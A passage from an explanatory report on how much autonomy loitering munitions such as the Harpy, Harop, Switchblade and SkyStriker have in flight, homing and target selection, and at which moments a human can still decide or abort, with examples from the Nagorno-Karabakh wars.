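# Autonomous flight and homing in loitering munitions, and what they do to human control

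## What loitering munitions do by themselves and where a person can decide

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before diving into a target. Israel began developing such munitions in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Radar crews move their equipment and switch it off, so an attacker may know which district a radar is in but not its exact position. A loitering munition can circle until the radar transmits, then attack it. A second generation of much smaller munitions followed the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Infantry can use these in place of mortars or artillery, and some are light enough to carry in a backpack. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, cite an estimate that the number of producing states grew from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. Thomas (2026), in *Strategic Intelligence*,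 sees loitering munitions as having an outsized effect on the conduct of war from Ukraine to the Middle East.

Most current loitering munitions fly themselves, often until the moment of impact. Their operators plan the flight, look at video, mark a target and watch the attack, which they can still break off on many models. How this affects human control depends on the locus of control, meaning who decides where, when and against what the weapon uses force, and at what point they decide it.

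### Missiles, drones and disputed borders

Loitering munitions are most similar to guided missiles. NATO's glossary, quoted in Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*, defines a missile as a self-propelled munition with a controlled course in flight, which also describes a loitering munition. The difference is how long a loitering munition can fly. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation and covers some 55 miles. Israel's Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles, and its maker now advertises nine hours. People who launch a loitering munition know roughly what kind of target it will hit and in what area, but they can leave the exact place and time open. If the operator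 has a datalink (a radio or cable connection that carries video to the operator and commands to the munition), the long flight also lets them call off an attack and try again, which many missiles do not allow.

A reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fires its missiles and flies home. A loitering munition has the warhead inside its body and destroys itself in the attack, so it can be far simpler and cheaper. Bode and Watts give estimates of $6,000 to $50,000 for the small American Switchblade 300, with the higher figure more likely. Some versions of the Reaper cost about $32 million, and each Hellfire missile it carries costs roughly $140,000.

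First-person-view drones, or FPVs, are small, fairly cheap machines that send an operator live video from the drone's viewpoint, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone glossary* (2025). A person wearing video goggles flies an attack FPV by hand, according to insideFPV's *Loitering Munitions vs FPV Kamikaze Drones*, a seller's comparison of the two. With a loitering munition, the operator indicates where it should go and an autopilot flies it there.

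Each of these distinctions has exceptions. Crews can send the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile to an area instead of at a target, and it searches there for armoured vehicles, much as a loitering weapon would (Boulanin and Verbruggen, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2017). The American company Teledyne FLIR promotes loitering munitions that troops can recover and reuse (ASDNews, *Recoverable Loitering Munitions Are More Cost-and Mission-Effective Than One-Way Attack Drones*, 2025). Turkey's Kargu-2 has four rotors, like an FPV, but still counts as a loitering munition.

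The names also overlap. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* notes that "kamikaze drone" and "suicide drone" are common in the press. Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) treats loitering munitions as a type of one-way attack drone, while Missile Matters classes long-range one-way attack drones as missiles. JAPCC's *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles*, by contrast, proposes a definition of unmanned aircraft that excludes cruise missiles.

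One disagreement over how to define loitering munitions bears directly on human control. Atherton reports a definition by the analyst Paul Scharre under which they search for, choose and attack targets on their own, with no possibility of human intervention. This fits the Harpy but excludes most weapons now called loitering munitions. Bode and Watts require only that the aircraft be expendable, uncrewed and able to hover over, detect and crash into targets. Their definition is more useful because it leaves the question of human control to be answered for each system. Most other disagreements only affect which weapons are counted. Boulanin and Verbruggen included only weapons that can loiter for more than 30 minutes, which excluded the Switchblade. Bode and Watts included the Switchblade but left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they were unsure that it is a loitering munition.

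### One mission in four stages

A mission runs through launch, flight to the area, waiting and attack.

Before launch, an operator enters the route and waiting area at a ground control station, usually a toughened laptop or tablet and sometimes a console in a vehicle, ship or aircraft. For some systems, the operator also enters the kinds of object to search for. The munition then leaves from a rail or tube, or rises straight up if it has rotors. Crews can also release some models from another aircraft, which Bode and Watts point out greatly widens the area where a strike might fall.

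On the way, the munition works out its position from satellite signals and steers from one entered position to the next. The ground station shows its altitude, speed, location and camera picture, and the operator can change its course or, on some systems, fly it manually. All of this depends on radio signals, which an opponent can drown out (jamming) or replace with false ones (spoofing). Makers offer more automation as the remedy. The head of AeroVironment, which builds the Switchblade, has argued that greater autonomy will make its munitions less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures.

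The munition circles or hovers over the area while its sensors search. Most models carry a video camera for daylight and an infrared camera that registers heat. Munitions for use against radars have a receiver for radar transmissions, either alongside the cameras or in place of them. The operator studies the picture sent back over the datalink, in some systems with the help of software that picks out possible targets. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions that Bode and Watts examined have total flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Whether a person can take part at this stage depends a good deal on the sensor, because a camera gives the operator a picture to judge, while a radar receiver alone does not show what is next to the radar.

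To attack, the operator typically selects an object on the screen. The munition then dives and tracks the object until the warhead detonates, either on contact or just above the target. In the supervised mode that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact. After an abort, the munition goes back to loitering, destroys itself or, in some cases, returns to base. The abort command, which manufacturers also call a wave-off, travels over the datalink, so an operator without a link cannot abort the attack.

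### Moving, targeting and homing

Boulanin and Verbruggen, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), built a dataset of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed, and sorted their automatic functions into five areas. Two of these matter most for loitering munitions. Mobility functions let a system direct its own movement without a person steering it; 277 of the 336 systems that could move at all had them. Targeting functions let a system find, identify, select or strike a target, and at least 154 systems used automation for some part of that work. (The other areas are intelligence gathering, cooperation between machines, and self-monitoring.)

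The division reflects a view of where human thinking is needed. Boulanin and Verbruggen observe that militaries mostly automate movement to relieve people during phases of a mission in which human thinking is not essential. Few would say that choosing what to destroy is one of those phases.

Bode and Watts name three mobility functions in loitering munitions: waypoint navigation, homing and autonomous navigation. In waypoint navigation, the munition flies through a series of positions that a person entered. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubt that this counts as autonomous, since the machine only follows coordinates.

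In a stricter sense, autonomous navigation means that the aircraft's onboard computer chooses or changes its path within limits that a person set. A clearer name for this is "autonomous route control". The American surveillance drone MQ-4C Triton, for example, can plan its own route, but a person still sets the speed, altitude and objective. Such functions are easy to use in the air because there are few obstacles. In a brochure, "autonomous navigation" may mean either waypoint navigation or route control. Bode and Watts found that many makers use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably when describing navigation.

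Homing means steering towards a target by following what a sensor picks up from it, such as heat, a radar signal or its shape in a video image. It often provides terminal guidance, which is the steering just before impact. On other weapons, a person does this steering by hand.

Homing does not fit well into the division between mobility and targeting. Boulanin and Verbruggen list it under mobility, next to the "follow-me" function that lets a robot trail a soldier. The two functions are technically alike, but a homing munition's movement ends in an explosion. Homing also requires tracking, which Boulanin and Verbruggen include in their list of targeting steps. Bode and Watts have the same difficulty, since they call homing a mobility function but record the tracking of moving targets under "autonomous attack" in their catalogue.

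There is a good argument that the overlap is harmless. Boulanin and Verbruggen reason that the automation in guided munitions generally only carries out an attack and has no part in selecting the target, because a person has already assigned it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, similarly says that what companies advertise as autonomy in loitering munitions is often only flight correction and manoeuvring to hit a target that a human operator identified.

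The argument holds if the munition hits the object the person marked and the reasons for marking it still apply at impact. The first condition fails if the tracker switches from the marked vehicle to one beside it, because a steering error has then changed the target. The second can fail even when the tracker works perfectly, for example if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. An operator who steers by hand has to look at the target to hit it, but a homing munition continues its attack even if nobody is looking, so the operator must keep watching for a reason to stop it.

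How the munition gets its target also matters. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe homing systems with a signature stored in memory before launch. With a video link, the operator can mark a particular object during flight, called an operator-designated target. In a third arrangement, software compares the sensor data with a target profile, the set of readings that the system treats as a target, and homing starts when they match. The final dive may look the same in all three cases, but in the third, no person has chosen the particular object to be hit.

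Software for such matching goes back to the 1970s. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen judged it rather rudimentary. They wrote that it recognised large, distinct objects such as tanks, but made many more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases, which Boulanin and Verbruggen take from Human Rights Watch, usually describe the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system may attack unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without human input. Atherton likens radar-hunting munitions to airborne mines because they react to anything with the characteristics their sensors can detect, though only while they can fly.

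As the term is commonly used, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without further human action after someone activates it. Legal definitions are separate and still changing. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review its directive on such weapons within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

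Definitions of these labels vary. If software finds a target and a person approves the strike, that person is in the loop under the Human Rights Watch scheme, because force needs a human command. Bode and Watts, who adapt a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, call the same arrangement "on the loop". They reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about a specific target or choose from a list that the system has generated. Unlike the simpler scheme, Sharkey's scale takes into account how much the person does before approving a strike. From here on, "in the loop" means only that each attack needs a person's approval, however carefully that person looked.

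### A catalogue of 24 systems

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* contains public information on 24 loitering munitions from 10 places of manufacture, which Watts and Bode (2023) collected to see which of these functions real weapons have. Eight of the weapons are Israeli and four are American. They chose the sample to cover established makers, newer ones and weapons with a combat record, and kept a few that never entered service, so it cannot be used to estimate shares of the world's arsenals. They used makers' brochures and defence ministries' releases first where they could, then filled gaps from the trade press, older catalogues and social media. Each entry has separate headings for attack, human control over targeting, and flight.

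All 24 systems appear to have at least some automated navigation. Makers or other sources say at least eight have software that recognises targets or objects. Makers advertise most of the systems as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly allow an abort. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and makers promote 18 for use in populated areas, where a reason to abort late in an attack is most likely to arise.

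The figure of eight includes the Kargu-2 and both models of the Switchblade. It leaves out the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, probably because a receiver tuned to radar frequencies did not count as recognition software. Yet Boulanin and Verbruggen had named both among only four loitering weapons in service that could find, track and attack a target entirely alone, so eight is not the number of systems that can attack unaided. The figure also does not fully support Bode and Watts's broader suggestion that the munitions they examined have a dormant ability to carry out a whole attack, from picking the target to hitting it, without human intervention. For some entries, the public evidence shows only automatic tracking of a target that an operator has already marked.

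Watts and Bode acknowledge the limits of their material, some of which is missing or inconsistent. Their catalogue lists electro-optical and infrared cameras on Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, an anti-radar munition, but their accompanying report describes it as having no electro-optical sensor. That detail determines whether an operator could look at the target at all.

Makers also have a stake in how their weapons are described, and may emphasise autonomy to buyers but downplay it before the United Nations. The Australian company DefendTex has said its systems will never acquire and attack a target without human authorisation. AeroVironment officials have said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Neither statement is evidence of what a given munition does in the field.

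The catalogue's most serious limit is that a weapon's documented capabilities do not show how an army uses it. A munition may have an autonomous mode that its owners never switch on, and outsiders rarely see the rules operators follow. Bode and Watts also warn that soldiers under fire may accept a system's suggestion uncritically, in which case the human approval described in the brochure would provide little real control. The catalogue stops in April 2023, so it can serve as a baseline for studying the later years of the war in Ukraine but does not cover them.

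### Four moments of decision

Stating when a person can decide, and who that person is, describes human control better than the phrase "in the loop". Bode and Watts find four points of control for the operator of the Harop, which has a camera and a two-way datalink: choosing the area, redirecting the munition in flight, inspecting the target before the attack, and calling off the attack. The same sequence works for other munitions if it also includes the people who made choices before the operator started work.

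| Moment | What a person can decide | What the munition does | Who holds the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Whether to launch, the route, the area, the time allowed, the kinds of target | Stores the plan and any target profile | Designer and planner |
| On the way | Whether to change the route or area, or to call off the mission | Flies the route and waits | Operator |
| Marking the target | Whether to attack this object now | Sends video and, in some systems, highlights objects | Operator, unless a stored target profile takes the place of marking |
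| After marking | Whether to let the attack run or abort it | Homes on the target | Operator, while the datalink works |

The designer decides what the sensors can detect and which readings count as a target, perhaps years before the munition is used and without knowing where that will be. The planner uses maps and intelligence to set the area and duration of the flight, but cannot know who will be there when the munition arrives. Only the operator sees the specific object that might be attacked, through a camera and for a limited time. With a backpack munition, the planner and operator may be the same soldier.

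Before launch, a person can thus only decide about a class of objects in an area, and that decision becomes vaguer as the area and the waiting time increase. The advocacy group Article 36, which Bode and Watts cite, concludes that a larger area and a longer period of independent operation reduce predictability and therefore human control. If the later decisions are automated, people have to make the earlier ones narrower to keep the same control, by choosing a smaller area, a shorter wait and a target profile that few civilian objects could match.

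A later decision is not always better. Bode and Watts emphasize that an operator near the front works under stress and may have very little time to judge a fleeting target. A planner with a day to study an isolated radar site could well decide more carefully, but cannot respond to anything that changes after launch.

The later chances to decide are also easier to lose, because redirecting, marking and aborting all normally depend on the datalink. If jamming cuts the link before anyone has marked a target, only the designer's and planner's choices govern what the munition does. If the link is cut after that, a munition that homes by itself may still be able to complete the attack, and the operator can no longer abort it.

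## Harpy and Harop: flying a planned route to a waiting area

The munition depends less on its datalink during the outward flight than at any later stage, because its route is stored on board. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, that fly out in the same way but attack differently. The Harpy searches for a radar and dives on it without anyone's approval, while the Harop sends video to an operator, who picks the target. They are otherwise similar enough for a fairly clean comparison between an attack with an operator and one without.

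### How the munition gets there

In waypoint navigation, the autopilot flies the aircraft to each position on the planner's list in turn. It repeatedly estimates the aircraft's position, works out the direction to the next point, and compares that with the direction the aircraft is actually moving. If a crosswind has pushed the aircraft to the left, the autopilot turns it slightly to the right. Once the aircraft is close enough to the point, the autopilot switches to the next one. At the end of the list, the munition circles or flies some other repeating pattern over the waiting area.

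None of this requires the munition to sense anything on the ground. The autopilot only corrects the difference between the planned path and its estimate of the munition's position. A bad estimate can therefore send the munition to the wrong place even when the autopilot works correctly, which is why jamming and spoofing of satellite signals matter so much. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* (Aviram, 2025) lists the radio link and cameras as sources of the estimate besides satellite signals. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite jamming.

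On a fixed route, every correction returns the aircraft to a path that a person planned, and a person with a datalink can change that path during the flight. Under autonomous route control, the onboard computer plans the new path. According to IAI's sales brochure *HAROP* (2025), the munition does something similar in the last part of its flight, when it plans an attack route and can approach from any direction in a shallow or steep dive. The Harpy also leaves its planned path when its receiver picks up a matching radar, and the radar's position then determines its course. If a newer version, the Harpy NG, cannot find its intended target, crews can have it attack a secondary one or ditch in a chosen area, according to Watts and Bode.

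These route changes affect human control to different degrees. If an operator has already picked a vehicle, a new angle of approach may change who is in the path of the blast, but the vehicle is still the target. When a Harpy leaves its circle, that turn also determines which object it will hit. For judging human control, it is therefore more useful to know what makes a munition change its route than whether it can.

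Boulanin and Verbruggen of SIPRI observe that militaries intend most self-navigating systems to navigate autonomously only where no opponent is interfering, because these systems cope badly with attempts to defeat their guidance. Missiles and guided munitions are the notable exception, and militaries generally do not expect to recover them.

### Harpy: a radar signal in place of an operator

The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with IAI's help, describes how both munitions fly a mission. A crew programs the Harpy on the ground and launches it from a canister, normally on a truck. The munition flies to its waiting area and circles there while its receiver searches for radar transmissions in frequency bands that people set beforehand. The munition compares each signal with a stored library of known air-defence radars and dives on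 the transmitter if the signal matches.

The planner does not need to know where the radar is, or even whether there is one. IAI promotes this as an advantage on its current Harpy page, and IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls the munition a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The planner sets the target profile, which here consists of radio signatures, and the area in which a match can lead to an attack.

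A radar crew can protect itself by switching the radar off. If the signal stops during the dive, the Harpy automatically breaks off and goes back to circling. But the radar cannot guide missiles at aircraft while it is off, so a Harpy overhead can keep an air-defence unit out of action for hours without hitting anything. This is the main military reason for having the Harpy circle for so long.

The Harpy aborts its dive automatically only if the radar stops transmitting, even when it has matched the wrong radar. On a version without a datalink, only the radar's operators can stop the attack. IAI did develop a datalink for the Harpy so that an operator could designate targets remotely, so this may not be true of every Harpy in service. Bode and Watts, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, point out that it is also unclear whether armies have fielded the Harpy in its autonomous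 mode at all.

### Harop: a camera and an operator

The Harop has the same general shape as the Harpy and uses the same launch canisters and ground control shelter. According to The Aviationist, IAI replaced the radar receiver with daylight and infrared cameras, and replaced automatic target matching with a human operator. Like the Harpy, the Harop flies to its waiting area by itself, while an operator checks its position and status from time to time. An operator with several Harops in the air selects one for the search and monitors the others. The operator directs that munition to the target area, studies the video, selects a target and starts the attack. If the target no longer meets the conditions for attack, the operator can abort and use the same munition against another target. Another Harop can inspect the damage.

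The Harop can spend most of its flight waiting. Autonomy Global's *IAI's Advanced HAROP Loitering Munition Gets Stealth Upgrade and Naval Integration* gives a top speed of 420 kilometres per hour, a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. At top speed, the munition would cover that distance in about half an hour. An early FlightGlobal account gave the Harop an endurance of only six hours, so the possible wait has become longer.

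Harop has an operator partly for technical reasons. Aviram explains that a radar seeker can detect, identify and lock on to a transmitter without human involvement, while a camera seeker has to separate a target from its background and still needs a person until it locks on. Only camera-guided munitions therefore need a datalink. Aviram expects affordable and reliable recognition software to remove this need. If it does, Harop attacks will involve a person only while an army, a manufacturer or a law requires it.

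| Moment | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Planner sets the route, the area and the radar signatures that count as targets | Planner sets the route and area, and can leave the target open |
| On the way | No further decision, unless the version has a datalink | Operator checks progress and can send the munition elsewhere |
| Marking the target | A match with the stored library replaces marking | Operator picks an object on the video |
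| After marking | The munition breaks off if the signal stops | Operator can abort while the datalink works |

The Harpy leaves nearly everything to the planner, which has made some armed forces uneasy. The United States, Germany and Britain all began work on loitering weapons that could attack without an operator, but none of the weapons got past development. Cost and technical problems were partly responsible, but Boulanin and Verbruggen also cite the controversy over automated targeting and a report that the US Air Force did not want a weapon it could not control at all times.

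Some analysts believe that the Harop, too, can home on radars by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen say it has both a human-in-the-loop mode and a fully autonomous mode, and they think armies reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Bode and Watts suggest that it may be technically able to strike without human assessment, even if its users keep a person in the loop.

IAI's own material suggests that the Harop has no radar seeker. The Harop brochure lists only a camera seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) calls that smaller weapon the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar seeker. IAI may be exaggerating how unusual the Mini Harpy is, and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang may also carry both kinds of sensor, but IAI is unlikely to be mistaken about its own Harop. The version now on sale probably cannot home on a radar signal, in which case Boulanin and Verbruggen's list of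 four loitering weapons that could attack alone should have three. An older version, or one made for a particular customer, could have had that ability. The shared equipment and the Harop's occasional nickname, "Harpy 2", may have added to the confusion.

The Mini Harpy is also evidence that a radar-hunting weapon can keep an operator involved. Watts and Bode describe how its receiver can point the camera towards a transmitter, so that a person can look at the radar and its surroundings before approving the attack. The weapon can also attack transmitters without that step, so an army that uses it chooses whether to involve an operator.

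### Does a larger area or a longer flight reduce control?

A Harpy's planner limits what can happen mainly by setting the area and the time allowed. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, explains why these limits might matter so much. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, which drew on the same collaboration for its own briefing (Article 36, 2016), so the two papers don't support the argument independently.

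Roff and Moyes reason that a commander controls a weapon by predicting what it will do in a particular setting, which requires accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. Even with the same technology, a wider area and a longer flight make the information about the context worse, because the area contains more people and objects, and more of them will have moved since the last report. Roff and Moyes reach the same conclusion about area and time as Article 36, but they combine these with two other factors, a less predictable weapon and a more complex environment, and qualify the claim with "in general".

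Roff and Moyes also argue from the law of war, which obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to spare civilians. They infer that people must exercise this judgement for each attack. But the law does not specify in practical terms how far apart the targets of one attack can be, or how long one attack can last. If a munition can search a whole district for nine hours, a government might call the entire flight a single attack and argue that the decision to launch covered everything in it. To prevent this, Roff and Moyes want a requirement of human control under which a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order. They acknowledge that the definition of an attack is still open, so it is unclear whether a Harpy NG begins a new attack when it gives up on its first target and goes after a secondary one.

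The effect of area is easy to put into numbers. The following is an illustration with invented figures, and it describes no real weapon. Suppose a munition attacks whatever matches its target profile, and some harmless objects in the area resemble the target. Then:

expected wrong matches = density of similar objects × area searched × chance of a false match

Suppose there is one similar object for every 10 square kilometres, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being falsely matched. A search circle with a radius of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres and contains about eight such objects, so the expected number of false matches is 0.08. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres and contains about 31 objects, which raises the expected number to 0.31. Doubling the radius quadruples the expected number of false matches because area grows with the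 square of the radius.

Search time affects the result when objects come and go. If an entirely new set of similar objects arrived every three hours, a nine-hour search would cover three sets and triple the result. The result is an upper limit on wrong strikes by a single munition, because the munition can explode only once and may find a real target first.

In the same formula, density and the chance of a false match count as much as area does, which weakens the argument about area. A large stretch of empty sea may be safer than a few streets. Few civilian objects transmit the way air-defence radars do, which helps explain why the Harpy has caused less alarm than a weapon that searched for vehicles would.

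However, the formula leaves out the danger to bystanders, which strengthens Roff and Moyes's case. A munition can match a radar correctly and still kill people in the building next to it. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted in 2017 that existing target recognition systems could not detect whether civilians were around a target, and a larger area includes more places where someone might be.

If an operator looks at every match and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones, the expected number of wrong matches that lead to an attack in the larger circle falls to about 0.03, less than half the figure for the smaller circle with nobody checking. The nine out of ten is also an invented figure, and a tired operator with a poor picture might reject far fewer.

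Defenders of long flights can also argue that waiting improves control. A crew cannot recall an artillery shell or an unguided rocket after firing it, but a Harop operator can watch a vehicle, wait for passers-by to leave and then decide whether to attack. IAI advertises this freedom to choose exactly when to attack. On this view, a longer wait gives the operator more of the information about context that Roff and Moyes want commanders to have.

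This works well for the Harop if the datalink holds and the operator uses the time. It does not work for a Harpy without a datalink, because nobody gets a better look while it circles and the planner's information only gets older. In one respect, such a Harpy compares badly with a shell fired at a known gun position, because the gunners have a particular object in mind and the shell lands soon afterwards. *Loitering Munitions*, a text that IAI sponsored on Naval News, describes the Harop's approach as "shoot first and then seek a target". That order is acceptable if a person looks for the target, but considerably riskier if the munition relies on a stored profile.

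Searching a large area is difficult even with the Harop, because the camera operator sees only a small part of it at a time and may know little about what lies just outside the picture. In promoting the Mini Harpy's extra receiver, Naval News compares searching without the cue it provides to looking through a straw.

Bode and Watts recommend controls on the duration and geographical area of such flights. A single limit for all loitering munitions would cut a Harop operator's time to observe as well as a Harpy's time to search unsupervised, so it would make more sense to set the tightest limits for flights in which no person will see the target. This approach fits Boulanin and Verbruggen's proposal that diplomats at the UN talks work through scenarios that vary the complexity of the area, the loitering time and the operator's role while the munition waits.

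### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

Azerbaijan has used the Harop in two rounds of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenian forces then held. In April 2016, a strike hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers. According to Watts and Bode, Artsrun Hovhannisyan, a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry, told the Russian news agency Ria Novosti that the weapon was a Harop and had killed seven people. Watts and Bode think this may have been the Harop's first use in combat. Boulanin and Verbruggen list the bus among six targets that Harops hit that month, along with artillery, air-defence systems and a military runway.

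Boulanin and Verbruggen add that Azerbaijan reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode, but their only source is an article from an Azerbaijani defence outlet. The target is also some evidence that a person was involved. A bus does not transmit like an air-defence radar, so a Harop that hit one almost certainly used its camera, and a camera-guided munition of that period would normally have needed a person to select the target.

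Someone probably approved the strike, but how that person made the decision is unknown. The operator may have had solid intelligence about this particular bus, or may have come across it while searching and had only its shape on a screen to go on. It is also unclear how long the operator watched, whether the operator could tell volunteers from civilian passengers on the video, and whether anyone considered an abort. These details matter because a bus full of villagers could look much the same from above.

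The second war lasted from 27 September to 10 November 2020. By then Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, as well as about 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, two other Israeli loitering munitions, according to SIPRI figures cited by Bode and Watts. Azerbaijan appears to have used these weapons mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, assembled soldiers, armour and supply lines. Footage from October seems to show a Harop destroying a radar belonging to an S-300 long-range air-defence system. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani foreign policy adviser, called the Harop "very effective".

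The operator's role is harder to reconstruct in the strikes on radars than in the bus strike. The analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that Azerbaijan converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted bait. He says that when Armenian air defences tracked and engaged the biplanes, Harops picked up the radar signals and dived on the transmitters. If Postma is right, the Harops may have selected their targets using a stored profile. But another sensor could have located the radars, and an operator could then have sent a camera-guided Harop to each position. Video of the impact would look the same in both cases. IAI's descriptions of the Harop's seeker make it more likely that an operator guided the Harops by camera, but they do not prove it.

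For many of the other losses, even the type of munition is uncertain, because open-source tallies of destroyed Armenian equipment do not specify which loitering munition made each strike. Bode and Watts expect that drones and loitering munitions caused some of the roughly 4,000 deaths among Armenian soldiers, but nobody has established how many.

In sponsored text on Naval News, IAI claims that "hundreds" of Harops have achieved 98 per cent mission success in combat. IAI does not name a war or define success. If the estimate of 50 Harops is about right, the figure cannot come from Azerbaijan's 2020 campaign alone. Such a success rate also does not show how often operators aborted an attack or how often they should have done so.

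## Switchblade, SkyStriker and Warmate: homing on a target the operator has marked

Once a Harop operator has picked a target on the video, the munition flies the rest of the attack by itself. Several smaller camera-guided munitions do the same. AeroVironment, now known as AV, makes the Switchblade in several sizes. The Switchblade 300 weighs 5.5 pounds and flies for about 15 minutes, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*, and the heavier Switchblade 600 flies for 40 minutes. Israel's Elbit Systems makes the SkyStriker, which weighs 35 kilograms and can wait over an area for up to two hours. The Warmate, from Poland's WB Group, weighs under 6 kilograms and flies for up to an hour. A WB Group spokesman said that thousands of munitions from the Warmate family have gone to Ukraine since 2014, according to Rozouvan (2025)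 in *Poland confirms thousands of Warmate loitering munitions delivered to Ukraine*.

### From a mark on the screen to a dive

Marking a target takes little effort. The Switchblade 600's operator taps the target on a tablet, which AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600* lists as "Tap-to-Target guidance". An Elbit official quoted by Watts and Bode described choosing a target for the SkyStriker as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen".

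The makers do not explain in their brochures what the software does next, but video trackers generally work in much the same way. The software stores what the marked object looks like, such as its outline and contrast with the ground, or its heat pattern in an infrared image. When the next image arrives a fraction of a second later, the software searches near the old position for the patch that matches best. It estimates the object's speed and direction by comparing the positions and allowing for the munition's own movement.

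The munition then steers towards where the object will be when the munition arrives. If a lorry is travelling at 10 metres a second and the munition is five seconds away, that point is 50 metres further along the road. The software repeats the cycle with each new image. It usually also updates the stored appearance, because a lorry looks different from 200 metres away than from a kilometre away.

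AeroVironment's staff describe the result similarly. Steve Gitlin, then the company's marketing chief, says in The War Zone's *We talk killer drones and the future of unmanned warfare* that the Switchblade follows a marked target that moves or changes direction. Wahid Nawabi, the company's head, says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Up Close With…Wahid Nawabi, CEO, chairman and president, AeroVironment* that the operator can choose the angle, side and time of the attack. Brian Young, who runs the company's loitering munitions business, told Osborn (2025), in *Tank destroying Switchblade drone now more lethal multi domain*, that the Switchblade "uses the pixels on that target" to steer into it and needs no satellite signal once it has locked on.

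Young's mention of pixels is apt because a basic tracker can follow an object without identifying it. It would follow a tractor just as it would a tank. The operator has to judge whether the pixels show a tank and whether attacking it is lawful.

AV is adding software that can recognise objects as well as follow them. According to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025), software on board the newer Switchblades can detect, classify and track people, vehicles and vessels. Young told Osborn that the company is working on processors that could find targets in an area where the user expects them and "do the endgame targeting for you". Such software could mark the target as well as follow it.

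### What the operator stops doing

A pilot who flies an FPV into a vehicle by hand has to watch the vehicle, guess where it is heading and keep correcting for wind until the picture cuts out, which is work a tracker would otherwise do. The War Zone's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* notes that this takes extensive training. The American company Anduril promotes its four-rotor munition, the Bolt-M, as a much simpler way to get similar results. Anduril says its software leaves the operator with four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike.

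With a homing munition, the operator no longer has to hold a course, keep the target in the middle of the picture or judge how far ahead of it to aim. They still have to choose an object, check that it is what it seems to be, watch the dive and abort if something is wrong. Anduril's list ends with the decision to strike, so it leaves out watching and aborting, the operator's only jobs once the munition is diving.

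The Warmate has several modes between manual flight and full automation. Bode and Watts describe modes in which it follows a route the operator entered, circles an area, flies straight in the direction the camera is pointing, or descends in a slow dive while the operator selects a target. In the camera-led mode, the operator is still steering in a sense, by moving the camera.

The usual argument for this automation is that it frees the operator to concentrate on the target. This is plausible, since a pilot struggling to hit a moving car has little attention left for a pedestrian beside it. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* advertises a lower operator workload but gives no measurements. Bode and Watts cite critics who consider it a myth that autonomous systems reduce workload. The operator may have less work but find it harder, because they have to understand what the automation will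 do and where its limits are. An army may also use the freed attention to have each operator control more munitions. WB Group says one person can control ten Warmates at once.

Automation also changes what happens when an operator has doubts. An FPV pilot who becomes unsure can ease off, circle for another look or steer less firmly, and the drone will probably miss. The operator of a homing munition has to send an abort command, because the attack continues while they hesitate.

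According to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, a person must complete an arming sequence before the attack, which provides "positive target confirmation". This should prevent a stray tap from starting an attack, but it cannot ensure that the operator has looked carefully. Someone who mistook a farm vehicle for a military one when marking it would probably make the same mistake when confirming it a moment later.

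### What makers mean by "autonomous"

Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025) calls the munition "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says it strikes "operator-designated targets". IsraelDefense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* (2017) called it "remotely operated" at its launch. The two descriptions are otherwise very similar, so the new label does not show that the weapon changed. According to Elbit's brochure, the SkyStriker navigates autonomously while cruising and loitering, then steers by its optical lock on the target during the attack. The full autonomy Elbit claims is therefore mostly autonomous flight. This fits Michael Horowitz's remark that the autonomy companies advertise is often only flight correction.

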